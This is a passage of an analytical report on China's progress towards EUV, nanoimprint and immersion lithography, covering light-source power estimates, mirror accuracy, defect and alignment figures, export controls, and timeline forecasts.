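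IT之家's *朗道燧岩 EUV 光源系统样机 2026 工博会首秀* (2026) gives the specifications from Langdao's website as a 1,000-watt drive laser firing 1,000 to 20,000 times a second, a conversion efficiency above 2%, an EUV output above 15 watts, and more than 100 hours of continuous running. No one outside the company has confirmed them. Langdao does not say where it measured the 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* presumes that it was at the plasma, because the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light.

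The arithmetic supports that. Conversion efficiency normally counts the usable light that the plasma emits over the half of space facing the collector mirror. Two per cent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts, which is close to the advertised output before any mirror has lost a photon. The industry measures power at the intermediate focus, after the collector, so the Langdao figure needs converting:

power at intermediate focus = power at plasma × share collected × mirror reflectivity × share that passes through the gas

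Suppose the collector catches 80% of the light, reflects half of that on average, and loses 15% of the remainder in the hydrogen that protects it. Then

15 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 5 watts

ASML's real sources did worse. To deliver 200 watts at the intermediate focus, they needed more than 20 kilowatts of laser power, about 5% of which was converted to EUV light. The plasma therefore emitted about 1,000 watts, and at most a fifth of that reached the focus. At that ratio, Langdao's source would deliver 3 watts. For 15 watts to reach the focus, its plasma would have to emit 44 to 75 watts, a conversion efficiency of 4.4% to 7.5%. A company that had achieved even 4.4% would be unlikely to advertise only "above 2%".

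| Source | Power at intermediate focus | Multiple of Langdao's estimated power |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao FlintNano, 2026 | About 3–5 W (estimate) | 1 |
| Cymer source in ASML's NXE:3100, 2012 | Up to 11 W | 2–4 |
| ASML NXE:3400B, 2018 | About 250 W | 50–80 |
| ASML's strongest commercial source, 2026 | 600 W | 120–200 |

Even the 15 watts may be a best case. Langdao gives the plasma a diameter of 60 micrometres and a brightness of 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle, of which half of space contains 2π). Multiplying the brightness by the plasma's area and by 2π gives

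100 × π × 0.03² × 2π ≈ 1.8 watts

That is about an eighth of the advertised output. The two figures probably describe different operating conditions. Langdao may have measured the brightness at a slower firing rate, or after the light had passed through some optics.

Staff at the fair said that 90% of the system was Chinese, but not whether they meant 90% of the parts or of the value. The rest is mainly key components that China has trouble importing, and the staff told 聯合新聞網 that Chinese firms can make these too, though less reliably. They also said that volume production of the low-power source on display, which could be used to test resists and inspect masks, was three to five years away. Langdao has a more powerful design, the FlintMicro, but has so far proved only its principle and has published no output figure for it. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML and Cymer needed about six years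 to get from 11 watts to 125–150 watts.

钛媒体's *厚度决定速度*, a long Chinese account of the project, is more optimistic. It argues that a two-year-old company could assemble such a source only because Chinese suppliers already made the vacuum systems, pumps and collector mirrors. ASML instead relies on a few exclusive suppliers, and the German company Trumpf makes its drive laser, which weighs more than 17 tonnes. China cannot buy that laser, so Langdao is developing its own carbon dioxide lasers. The argument is a good reason to expect further progress, but parts made for a 15-watt source may not survive in a 250-watt one.

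Korean experts were more sceptical about why China publicises such prototypes. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the message was partly that sanctions had failed and Washington should lift them. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University cited pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These motives don't make the hardware fake, but if the announcements are meant to weaken Western resolve, they can do so years before any Chinese machine prints a chip. Officials in The Hague and Washington therefore have reason to ask first for the light source's power at the intermediate focus.

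### Solid-state lasers

ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers, which are hard for China to import and are covered by foreign patents. Several Chinese groups have turned to solid-state lasers, which tend to be smaller and waste less electricity. Chinese industry already uses solid-state lasers widely, and according to a columnist quoted by Asia Times, China accounts for about 34% of patent filings in the field.

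Lin Nan leads the best-known group. He worked on light sources at ASML until 2021, then worked at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, and moved to Beihang University in October 2025. Reuters counted eight patent applications on EUV sources from his Shanghai team in 18 months. In March 2025 the team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42% with a 1,064-nanometre laser. A Dutch research centre that works with ASML had reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019. Lin's team thinks 6% is possible in theory, compared with about 5.5% for a commercial source. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin works at the Shenzhen laboratory.

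The laser's wavelength explains much of the remaining gap. Laser light can penetrate a plasma only up to a critical density, which is inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength. Lin's laser has about one-tenth the wavelength of a carbon dioxide laser, so its light reaches plasma about 100 times denser. Dense plasma emits strongly, but it also reabsorbs much of its own 13.5-nanometre light and spreads the rest over wavelengths that the mirrors do not reflect.

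A less efficient source needs a more powerful laser. If a fifth of the light reaches the intermediate focus, a 250-watt source needs 1,250 watts at the plasma. That takes about 37 kilowatts of laser power at 3.42% conversion efficiency, compared with 23 kilowatts at 5.5%. Lin's laser can deliver up to 600 millijoules per pulse, and a laser that delivered that much 50,000 times a second would average 30 kilowatts. Asia Times compares the experimental laser's power to that of tattoo-removal machines. Solid-state lasers could speed up China's EUV effort if its laser industry can scale them up, because it would not have to copy Trumpf's lasers. They could also slow it down, since nobody has yet run a chip factory on them.

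EUVIC Optics, a Shenzhen company founded in 2023 and also known as EuvLight, follows the same route. In November 2026 it closed the first part of a funding round of about 50 million yuan, or $7 million (*快科技's 攻坚EUV核心部件！国产EUV光源企业获5000万元融资 (2026)*). Its partners are developing high-power solid-state lasers, explicitly to get around export controls on carbon dioxide lasers. Its light source uses a wide nozzle, which clogs less easily than a narrow one, to produce small tin droplets with larger gaps between them. An array of small mirrors, like an insect's eye, replaces the single large collector and should be cheaper to make and repair. A carbon-nanotube film and a flow of hydrogen keep tin off the mirrors.

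Any film in the light's path absorbs some of it, while an array of mirrors loses some at the joints and needs more careful alignment. EUVIC's working prototype fits on a desk. Its chief executive told TecnoAndroid (*EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*) that it is suitable for inspecting chips and developing resists. The company says it could scale the design up to the power a lithography machine needs, but has not demonstrated this.

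Claims about desktop sources can be exaggerated. In *Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China*, Chen (2025) reposted a South China Morning Post article that said Chinese engineers were using one to manufacture 14 nm chips. Factories normally make such chips with immersion machines, and a desktop source, with its low light output, would be far too slow to replace them.

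### Discharge plasma and accelerators

At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group uses a small laser to vaporise tin and then a high-voltage discharge between electrodes to heat the vapour. Because electricity does most of the heating, the source doesn't need a large laser. Chinese media put its output at around 100 watts, again without saying where it was measured. If the figure is for light at the plasma, and a collector lost as much light as ASML's does, 20 to 34 watts would reach the intermediate focus.

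ASML itself used discharge sources in its demonstration tools and some of its NXE:3100 machines before it settled on laser-produced plasma. In a discharge source, the electrodes sit close to the plasma, which heats and erodes them more as the power rises. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* accepts that discharge sources are simpler and cheaper for inspection, but questions whether that holds for lithography. A discharge source could get China a working test machine sooner, but China would then probably have to switch to another source for production.

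Tsinghua University has proposed a light source that uses no tin. Electrons would circulate in a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and a laser would group them into bunches shorter than the wavelength of EUV light. Electrons bunched this tightly radiate in step, so their power rises with the square of their number, whereas the power of electrons radiating at random rises only in proportion to their number. Such a ring could in principle supply far more light than a tin source, without debris that fouls the collector. The American company xLight proposes a related system, in which one accelerator building would supply the scanners of two neighbouring factories.

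One fault in an accelerator would also stop every scanner connected to it, and the builder would have to develop a way to distribute the light between them. Tsinghua's ring remains an academic project. Some articles have confused it with the High Energy Photon Source, a large synchrotron in Beijing. TechInsights regards synchrotrons as useful for research but impractical for manufacturing.

### Mirrors, stages, masks, resist and software

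Chinese brokers cited by 钛媒体 estimate that the light source accounts for only about 15–20% of a lithography machine's value, compared with 24–33% for the projection optics and 12–15% for the stages. The optics are probably China's hardest remaining problem. Two of Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged ASML's machines mainly because its builders had struggled to get mirrors like Zeiss's.

A rule of thumb in optics shows how accurate the mirrors have to be. An image stays sharp if the combined error in the light's path is less than one-fourteenth of the wavelength, or about 0.96 nanometres for EUV. Light travels both into and out of a dent, which doubles the error, and random errors from six projection mirrors add up as the square root of their number. Each mirror can therefore deviate by only

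0.96 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres

That is about the width of one atom. The same rule gives a total of 13.8 nanometres for the 193-nanometre light of an immersion machine. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* compares the largest bump on a Zeiss mirror to a toy car on the surface of the Earth.

The Changchun institute has gone furthest among Chinese mirror makers. One of Reuters' sources credited it with making the prototype operational but said its optics still needed significant refinement. In March 2025 the institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. EUV mirrors must be highly reflective as well as accurately shaped, because light losses compound from one mirror to the next. China has also yet to solve optics for DUV, the easier wavelength. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the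 country's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses.

Overlay is the closest thing to a public measure of the stages that carry the mask and wafer. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a 248-nanometre machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres. The immersion machines that the Dutch government put under licence in 2023 had an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. SMEE's machine prints coarse layers that do not need such accuracy, so the gap reflects what SMEE sells for production, not the best it can do in a laboratory. An EUV stage must also move in a vacuum, where it cannot float on a cushion of air as the stages of many DUV machines do.

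Developing EUV masks and resists requires EUV light even before a scanner exists. A defect buried inside an EUV mask may be visible only at 13.5 nanometres, and resist makers need the same wavelength to see how a new material reacts. 钛媒体's *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* describes Chinese inspection companies starting to adopt EUV light. Inspection is a realistic market for sources of a few watts, and work on them would also help a future scanner. The rest of the world buys its resists mainly from Japan, whose government could restrict them as it restricts chipmaking equipment. Reuters gives no performance figures for the masks or resist in the Shenzhen project.

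The most concrete example of Chinese software is Langdao's simulation of tin plasma, which it uses to design its own light source and compares to the Dutch centre's work. A scanner needs much more software, including programs that correct the alignment and dose of each exposure while the wafer moves. ASML has refined its programs for years with data from customers' production lines, and a Chinese competitor can collect equivalent data only by running machines in factories.

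### From light to chips, and from chips to production

ASML had its first working prototype in 2001. The first full-size test chips followed in 2008, and phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. The Shenzhen machine is at a stage ASML reached before 2008. China should be able to move faster than ASML did, since it has former ASML engineers and knows which design works. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who once worked at ASML, told Reuters that a usable Chinese light source was "no doubt" feasible and that only the timing was uncertain.

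A chip factory also needs the machine to run nearly all the time. Langdao claims 100 hours of continuous operation. At the top firing rate, that would be 7.2 billion pulses, while collectors in ASML's machines lasted more than 100 billion in 2017. ASML's machines were working about 90% of the time when chipmakers accepted them for production in 2018. Ahn told The Korea Herald that controlling particles and the hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of know-how. He thought a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for mass production was unlikely within ten years.

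The light source's power determines how much each exposure costs. A machine with a 3-to-5-watt source and the same mirrors and dose as ASML's 125-watt machine of 2016 would print three to five wafers an hour. The table spreads the price of a machine over five years of use. It assumes $200 million for an EUV machine and $65 million for an immersion machine, uptime of 90% for ASML's machines and 70% for a Chinese one, and the patterning steps that Tom's Hardware counted for a 7 nm chip.

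| Machine | Wafers an hour | Machine cost per exposure | Exposures per 7 nm wafer | Machine cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML immersion | 275 | $6 | 34 | About $200 |
| ASML EUV, current model | 195 | $26 | 9 | About $230 |
| Chinese EUV with a 125 W source | 85 | $77 | 9 | About $690 |
| Chinese EUV with a Langdao-sized source | 4 | $1,630 | 9 | About $15,000 |

The table doesn't count the processing steps and defects that EUV avoids. Avoiding them makes ASML's machines worth buying even for 7 nm chips, and might make a Chinese machine with a 125-watt source worthwhile too. A machine with a source like Langdao's would not be worthwhile, and it would have to compete with several hundred immersion machines that Chinese factories already own. Immersion machines become less adequate with each new generation of chips, so EUV would be worth more to China at 5 nm and below.

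Low yield could erase the savings from EUV in the first few years. If a new process left one fatal defect per square centimetre, a quarter of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors would work, but only about 2% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its latest AI processors. The first Chinese EUV chips are therefore likely to be small. In the November 2026 interview covered by 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the gap lay as much in long-term stable operation as in the optics and the light source. Fouquet has a commercial interest in persuading Washington that China is far behind and that tighter controls would only make China work harder, but ASML's history supports him on this point.

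A government may care less about cost than a chipmaker does. One machine printing four wafers an hour could pattern about 2,700 wafers a year at nine exposures each. By the end of 2025, SMIC could already make roughly half a million wafers a year at 7 nm and below. The machine's output might be enough for a few military chips, but it would add almost nothing to China's supply of AI processors.

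## 2025 and 2026: nanoimprint as a way round EUV

Weak light sources and imperfect mirrors are holding back China's EUV machines. Nanoimprint machines need no EUV light source or mirrors because they press a mould into liquid resist, and they can make lines about as fine as EUV does. Canon of Japan put one on general sale in 2023, and the Chinese company Prinano delivered its first in 2025. But by early December 2026, no chipmaker had announced volume production of processors or memory chips with nanoimprint.

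### From mould to wafer

To make a mould, manufacturers draw one layer of the circuit with an electron-beam mask writer and etch the pattern into a quartz plate. The writing takes at least eight hours (Koch and Patel, 2025, *Nanoimprint Lithography*), so they do not press this master onto wafers. They stamp copies from it and stamp the working moulds from those copies. Each working mould covers the same field as a standard lithography machine.

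The nanoimprint machine repeats five steps for each of the roughly 100 fields on a wafer:

1. An inkjet printer deposits droplets of resist, placing more of them where the pattern needs more material.
2. Gas pressure makes the centre of the mould bulge by about 10 micrometres. The centre touches the resist first and pushes any excess outwards as the rest of the mould comes down.
3. The resist flows into the mould's grooves. Microscopes look through the transparent mould at marks on the wafer, and the machine nudges the mould into line.
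4. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
5. The machine lifts the mould off in less than a tenth of a second.

A thin film of hardened resist, the residual layer, remains between the printed lines. The factory has to etch this film away before etching the material beneath. If the film is uneven, the finished lines are uneven too, so toolmakers advertise how thin and even they can make it.

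### Why fine lines are the easy part

Nanoimprint uses no lens, so the width of the lines depends on the mould. Canon's specification page for its machine, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, gives a minimum line width of 14 nanometres, and Canon expects to reach 10 with better moulds. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, reported in *Evaluation of alignment accuracy for nanoimprint lithography* (2022) that it had printed lines and gaps of 14 nanometres in a single step. That is close to the 13 nanometres that a standard EUV machine can print.

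A mould is harder to make than an ordinary mask because it has to carry the pattern at its final size, not four times larger. Koch and Patel put the smallest features on advanced masks at about 40 nanometres and those on an equivalent mould at about 20. For lines near 10 nanometres, mould makers need multiple patterning, according to a review by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (2025). But they need it only for the master mould, whereas SMIC has to repeat it on every wafer.

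Rough edges on the mould also end up on the chip. Koch and Patel report that Kioxia and the American memory maker Micron expect to need double patterning on the wafer as well for features below 20 nanometres. Kioxia's 14-nanometre lines therefore show that the method can print at that size, but not that the lines are smooth enough for a product.

### Defects, worn moulds and speed

A nanoimprint mould touches each wafer about 100 times, whereas an ordinary mask never touches it. Sometimes the resist fails to fill a groove or a fine line collapses, and these defects occur at random. A particle trapped under the mould can do more harm, because it may damage the mould, which then stamps the same flaw into every later field.

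Doug Resnick of Canon's American nanoimprint subsidiary presented five months of test results in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (2026). Random defects never exceeded 0.03 per square centimetre, which he considers low enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, a flash memory with vertically stacked cells. Memory makers can include spare cells to replace faulty ones, but logic chips such as processors tolerate far fewer defects. The Japanese agency gives a rough limit of 0.01 for logic chips and says that tests with strict particle control have met it.

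Those figures are for one imprinted layer. Suppose a factory imprinted ten layers of a 400-square-millimetre AI die and every defect ruined a die. The share of dies that survived the ten imprints would be

at 0.03 defects per cm²: exp(−4 × 10 × 0.03) ≈ 30%

at 0.01 defects per cm²: exp(−4 × 10 × 0.01) ≈ 67%

Defects from the rest of the process would reduce the yield further. At SMIC's estimated yield of 35% for such a die, the total would be 10% to 23%. The actual loss would be smaller, since the 35% already includes defects from multiple-patterning steps that imprinting would replace.

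Koch and Patel say a mould lasts about 50 wafers, based on the experience of customers trying the machine. In slides, Resnick assumes 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. An ordinary mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. Even Canon's figure seems to allow repeating defects to build up to 0.1 per square centimetre, or nearly one in each 8.6-square-centimetre field. If a field held two AI dies, a single flaw in the mould would ruin half the dies on every wafer until the factory replaced the mould.

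Such flaws are hard to find because, according to Resnick, electron-beam inspection is too slow and optical inspection is not sharp enough. Imprinting ten layers on each of 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025, would use 9,000 moulds a month if each lasted 50 wafers, or 225 if each lasted 2,000. Canon's copying machine is designed to make four moulds an hour, so four machines could supply even 9,000. Inspecting them all would be the problem, since Koch and Patel estimate that checking a mould takes about as long as using it up.

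Speed matters less. Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds, and other tasks add roughly 10%, so one station prints

3,600 / (100 × 1.3 × 1.1) ≈ 25 wafers an hour

Canon combines four stations in one machine to reach 100 wafers an hour, about half the rate of ASML's current EUV model. Koch and Patel estimate that this machine costs a tenth as much as an EUV machine, so its machine cost per wafer is about a quarter of EUV's. Canon also claims that the machine uses 90% less electricity. These savings do not account for the cost of the moulds or the ruined chips.

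### Who has used Canon's machine

Canon started work on nanoimprint in 2004 and bought Molecular Imprints, an American start-up, in 2014. In July 2017 it announced that it had supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C nanoimprint machine to Toshiba Memory, which later became Kioxia, and called this significant progress towards mass production (Canon, 2017). Canon (2026) still described Kioxia's machine as being in "mass production verification", and said other chipmakers were evaluating the technology. Canon expects nanoimprint to contribute to growth only in 2029–2030, according to its business plan. It had hoped to sell 10 to 20 machines a year within two to four years, according to *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (van Gerven, 2025).

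Huxiu's *绕开DUV的中国答卷* (2026) says that Canon's nanoimprint technology has entered high-volume production, which Canon's own report contradicts. It also says that Samsung used nanoimprint in 2020 to mass-produce flash memory with 176 layers, but its source is a Chinese consultancy, not Samsung. Samsung's best-documented link to Canon's machine is through the Texas Institute for Electronics, which Samsung backs and to which Canon shipped a machine for research and prototypes (Canon 2024).

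SK Hynix has tested nanoimprint too. In 2023 it denied a Korean report that it would use the technology to make 3D NAND in 2025 (Fan, *SK Hynix denies using NIL equipment for 3D NAND production in 2025*). Both Korean companies have chosen high-aperture EUV for future DRAM, the working memory in computers, according to ASML (2026) and Choi (2026), in *SK hynix*. But they can buy EUV machines, so their choice does not prove that nanoimprint would be useless to a Chinese company that cannot.

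At a 2024 conference covered in SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*, Micron engineer Tomohiro Iwaki described the company's DRAM tests. He said nanoimprint could print lines at a 40-nanometre pitch and met the general overlay requirement. He thought it could replace EUV for some of the less demanding layers, but defect levels still needed checking and short-lived moulds might cost too much. Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon said most defects in its evaluation were already on the wafers when they reached the machine. This only partly supports Canon's case, because wafers in a working factory always arrive with some particles on them.

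### Prinano's two machines

Prinano, based in Hangzhou, delivered its PL-SR machine to a Chinese maker of specialised chips in August 2025. Like Canon's machine, it stamps one field at a time. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* reports line widths below 10 nanometres and a residual layer less than 10 nanometres thick that varies by less than 2 nanometres. The line width is finer than Canon's, but it depends mainly on the mould. According to van Gerven's *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (2025), Prinano has not disclosed the machine's overlay, and its speed is unclear. The company says it has completed initial tests for memory, small displays, photonics and chip packaging, but does not mention processors.

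The PL-AS, from June 2026, uses air pressure to press a mould onto a whole 8-inch wafer at once. Shenzhen Litra Technology uses it to make photonic chips, which guide light instead of electric current. Prinano says the two companies have validated mass production without DUV machines at about a tenth of the usual cost, as Liu reported in *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear*. Outsiders cannot check the saving because Prinano has published no yields, shipments, customer orders or independent tests, according to HK01's *繞開荷蘭巨頭ASML 中國首台納米壓印光刻機交付 製造成本降9成*.

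Avoiding DUV is also only a modest advance here. Immersion machines print 12-inch wafers, so a photonics factory using 8-inch wafers would otherwise have bought an older DUV machine without water under the lens. The Dutch licensing rules on immersion machines do not cover these older machines.

### Alignment compared with what a processor needs

Canon guarantees an overlay error of 4 nanometres or less. On Resnick's test wafers, which seem to date from December 2021, the error averaged 2.2 to 2.4 nanometres relative to a layer printed by an immersion machine. Huxiu gives a newer figure of 1.8 nanometres, but there one machine printed both layers, which is an easier test because some of a machine's errors repeat from layer to layer and cancel out.

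ASML's machines measure marks all over one wafer while they expose another. Canon's machine has only one wafer stage and reads marks only at the corners of each field. To correct errors, it squeezes the mould with 16 small actuators and heats parts of it with a laser. Koch and Patel think Canon can fix the remaining error but may have to redesign much of the machine.

Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues (2024), also of Canon, allow an error of 15–20% of the half-pitch on critical DRAM layers. Applying that rule to processors gives a rough idea of what they need:

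| Finest layer | Half-pitch | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 6 nm process | About 20 nm | 3–4 nm |
| SMIC's densest process | About 16 nm | 2.4–3.3 nm |
| A 5 nm process, by Canon's description | 15 nm | 2.3–3 nm |

The next table compares the machines with the strictest of these layers.

| Machine | Published alignment error | For a layer that allows 2.3–3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's current EUV model | 1.5–2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware | Good enough |
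| Canon, test wafers | 2.2–2.4 nm on average | Borderline |
| Canon, guaranteed | 4 nm or less | Not good enough |
| Prinano PL-SR | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Prinano PL-AS | Tunable to below 100 nm, according to TrendForce's *China's Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) | More than 30 times too large |

Canon's result still leaves doubts about alignment. If two imprinted layers each align to the same earlier layer with an independent error of 2.4 nanometres, the error between them is √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 nanometres. One point on Canon's best wafer was 6.3 nanometres out of place. Koch and Patel are stricter and call nanoimprint's error about four times too large. If they mean the guaranteed figure, the requirement would be near 1 nanometre.

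An error of 100 nanometres would put a connection more than three wires away from the one it should touch in a 5 nm chip. The same error matters far less in photonics, where the channels that guide light are typically several hundred nanometres wide. Huxiu says nanoimprint works best for products with fewer than about ten layers, such as photonic chips, sensors and the optics in augmented-reality glasses. An AI processor has about a dozen of the finest layers and dozens of others.

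Memory falls between the two. 3D NAND tolerates more defects and looser alignment, so Chinese memory makers could plausibly use a domestic nanoimprint machine for it first. DRAM would matter more for AI, because the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks is made from it. But critical DRAM layers at a half-pitch of 14 nanometres allow an alignment error of only 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres, and Prinano has published nothing to suggest that its machines can align that precisely.

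### Export rules

Koch and Patel say American export controls cover Canon's machine because it can print features well below 45 nanometres and align them to within 4 nanometres. They think Japan probably restricts it too. TrendForce's *China's Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) reports that Canon's chief executive has confirmed restrictions on sales to China. But Huxiu says Japan did not single out nanoimprint machines for its strictest controls when it expanded its control list from 23 to 37 categories in March 2026. Both accounts could be right if an older Japanese rule already covers the machine.

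The American exemption for Japanese exporters leaves Tokyo to decide whether Canon can ship a machine from Japan to China. Washington controls any export of the machine in Texas. Koch and Patel warn that Japan's rules do not stop a foreign buyer from re-exporting a machine, so one could reach SMIC through a third country.

A re-exported machine would still need a steady supply of moulds and resist. The Japan Science and Technology Agency describes a largely Japanese supply chain, in which Dai Nippon Printing makes the moulds for Canon's system and Fujifilm makes the resist. Tokyo could restrict both. A Chinese factory that made its own moulds would need some of the world's most precise mask writers, whose leading suppliers are in Austria and Japan. Foreign governments have less control over Prinano, which can sell finished machines within China without their permission.

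## 2026: Chinese immersion machines and the forecasts

Immersion machines pattern all of China's 7 nm chips. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed firm in Shanghai had started manufacturing them. ASML's shares fell by more than 8% at one point that day and closed 5.8% lower, according to *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). The next day, Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the firm as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed source.

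### Who builds the machines

Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. Company records show that it was founded in August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders, and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Potkin's source said Aishengna had taken in teams from two other lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

SMEE, founded in 2002, was long the state's main lithography company but sold little to chip factories. According to the AI Futures Project, it earned about $50 million from a 248-nanometre machine in the early 2010s, then dropped the product for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a finer 193-nanometre dry machine (with no water under the lens) but never sold it steadily. In November 2026 it displayed a model of a newer dry machine. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*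 reports SMEE's claim that such machines have helped to make more than 10 million wafers and work over 92% of the time. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) adds its claim that Chinese suppliers make over 90% of the key parts. If these claims are right, SMEE has learned to keep machines running in factories, which is the hard part of the business. But these machines print coarse layers, so they are little evidence that SMEE can make immersion machines.

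Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, has moved faster. It is an offshoot of SiCarrier, the toolmaker close to Huawei. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, SMIC was probably still printing its first test patterns rather than chips, and there was a plan to put such machines on production lines from 2027.

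Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei plays "a project management role" in this effort, as TNW reported. Huawei tests the Yuliangsheng machine on its own production lines and has invested in the precision optics maker Fujian Zhiqi Photonics and the light source maker Beijing RSLaser. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

Reports disagree about how many machines there are. The Information's sources expected about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. According to TNW, Yuliangsheng expects to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, but that number may include dry machines, or Yuliangsheng may still build some outside Aishengna. "Mass production"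 overstates any of these counts. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025. Five machines would be under 4% of that, and 20 about 15%.

### What they can print

The machines print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure and could make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The Financial Times likened Yuliangsheng's machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale about six years before the NXT:1980i that China mostly imports. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or its overlay, which will decide whether it can make 7 nm chips. The machines could plausibly serve 28 nm factories within a few years. The case for 7 nm so far rests only on the expectation that multiple patterning will work on these machines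 as it does on ASML's.

Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so industry insiders cited by TNW say the Zeiss lenses in Yuliangsheng's machine may have come from the Chinese second-hand market. A lithography machine also needs a coater beside it to spread and develop the resist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the world's coater sales in 2022, and Chinese companies under 1% of the market for immersion resist. Japan could therefore stop a Chinese immersion machine by withholding coaters or resist, even without cutting off parts for the machine itself.

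### Why immersion could matter sooner than EUV

A Chinese immersion machine would fit into a process that SMIC already runs, whereas a Chinese EUV machine would have to do something no Chinese factory has ever done. The immersion machine could start with some of the dozens of less demanding layers in a 7 nm chip, which would free an ASML machine for the critical ones.

However, more immersion machines increase 7 nm chip output only where machines are scarce, and they were not what limited SMIC's output in 2025. CXMT may need them more. It makes the memory that Huawei lacks, has no EUV machines, and is expanding towards 350,000 wafers a month, up from 40,000 in 2020. Tom's Hardware therefore expects lithography to limit its growth. But TNW reports that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so even CXMT does not need more immediately.

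For the next few years the Chinese machines are mainly insurance against export bans. The MATCH Act would ban both sales and servicing for all three intended buyers. Chinese-made machines would reduce the damage from a sales ban, and Chinese-made parts would reduce the damage from a servicing ban. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most machines in China but cannot use American parts under export controls. The light source is probably the most useful part to make in China because it is a separate unit. A good Chinese laser could in principle replace a worn-out one on an ASML machine, whereas a lens is much harder to swap. RSLaser's 193-nanometre prototype, however, is meant for 90 and 65 nm machines, well short of what immersion needs.

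The new machines compete with the old ones for parts and engineers. A Zeiss lens installed in a Yuliangsheng machine can't be used to repair an ASML machine. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that a servicing ban would force China to divide its few lithography engineers between maintaining old machines and developing new ones. That argument will weaken as RSLaser and others improve, so Washington gains less from a ban the longer it waits.

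### The June forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and The Substrate, another online publication, published the most explicit forecast so far. They chose two milestones: large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion machines, and of 5 nm or finer chips on Chinese EUV machines. They then asked how long the same journey took ASML and its customers:

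date for China = China's starting year + (year the milestone was reached elsewhere − year of the matching start elsewhere)

Their industry method matches the start of China's whole effort with the start of the world's, while their product method matches China's latest machine with an old ASML machine. The table shows the recalculated figures.

| Milestone and method | Journey elsewhere | Added to China's start | Result |
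|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion, industry, early | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018): 30 years | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion, industry, late | ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018): 27 years | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion, product, early | ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980i (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
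| 7 nm immersion, product, late | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry, early | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020): 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry, late | The same 23 years | Huawei's push into toolmaking, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product, early | Demonstration tools of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm (2020): 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
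| 5 nm EUV, product, late | Demonstration tools of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm (2020): 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

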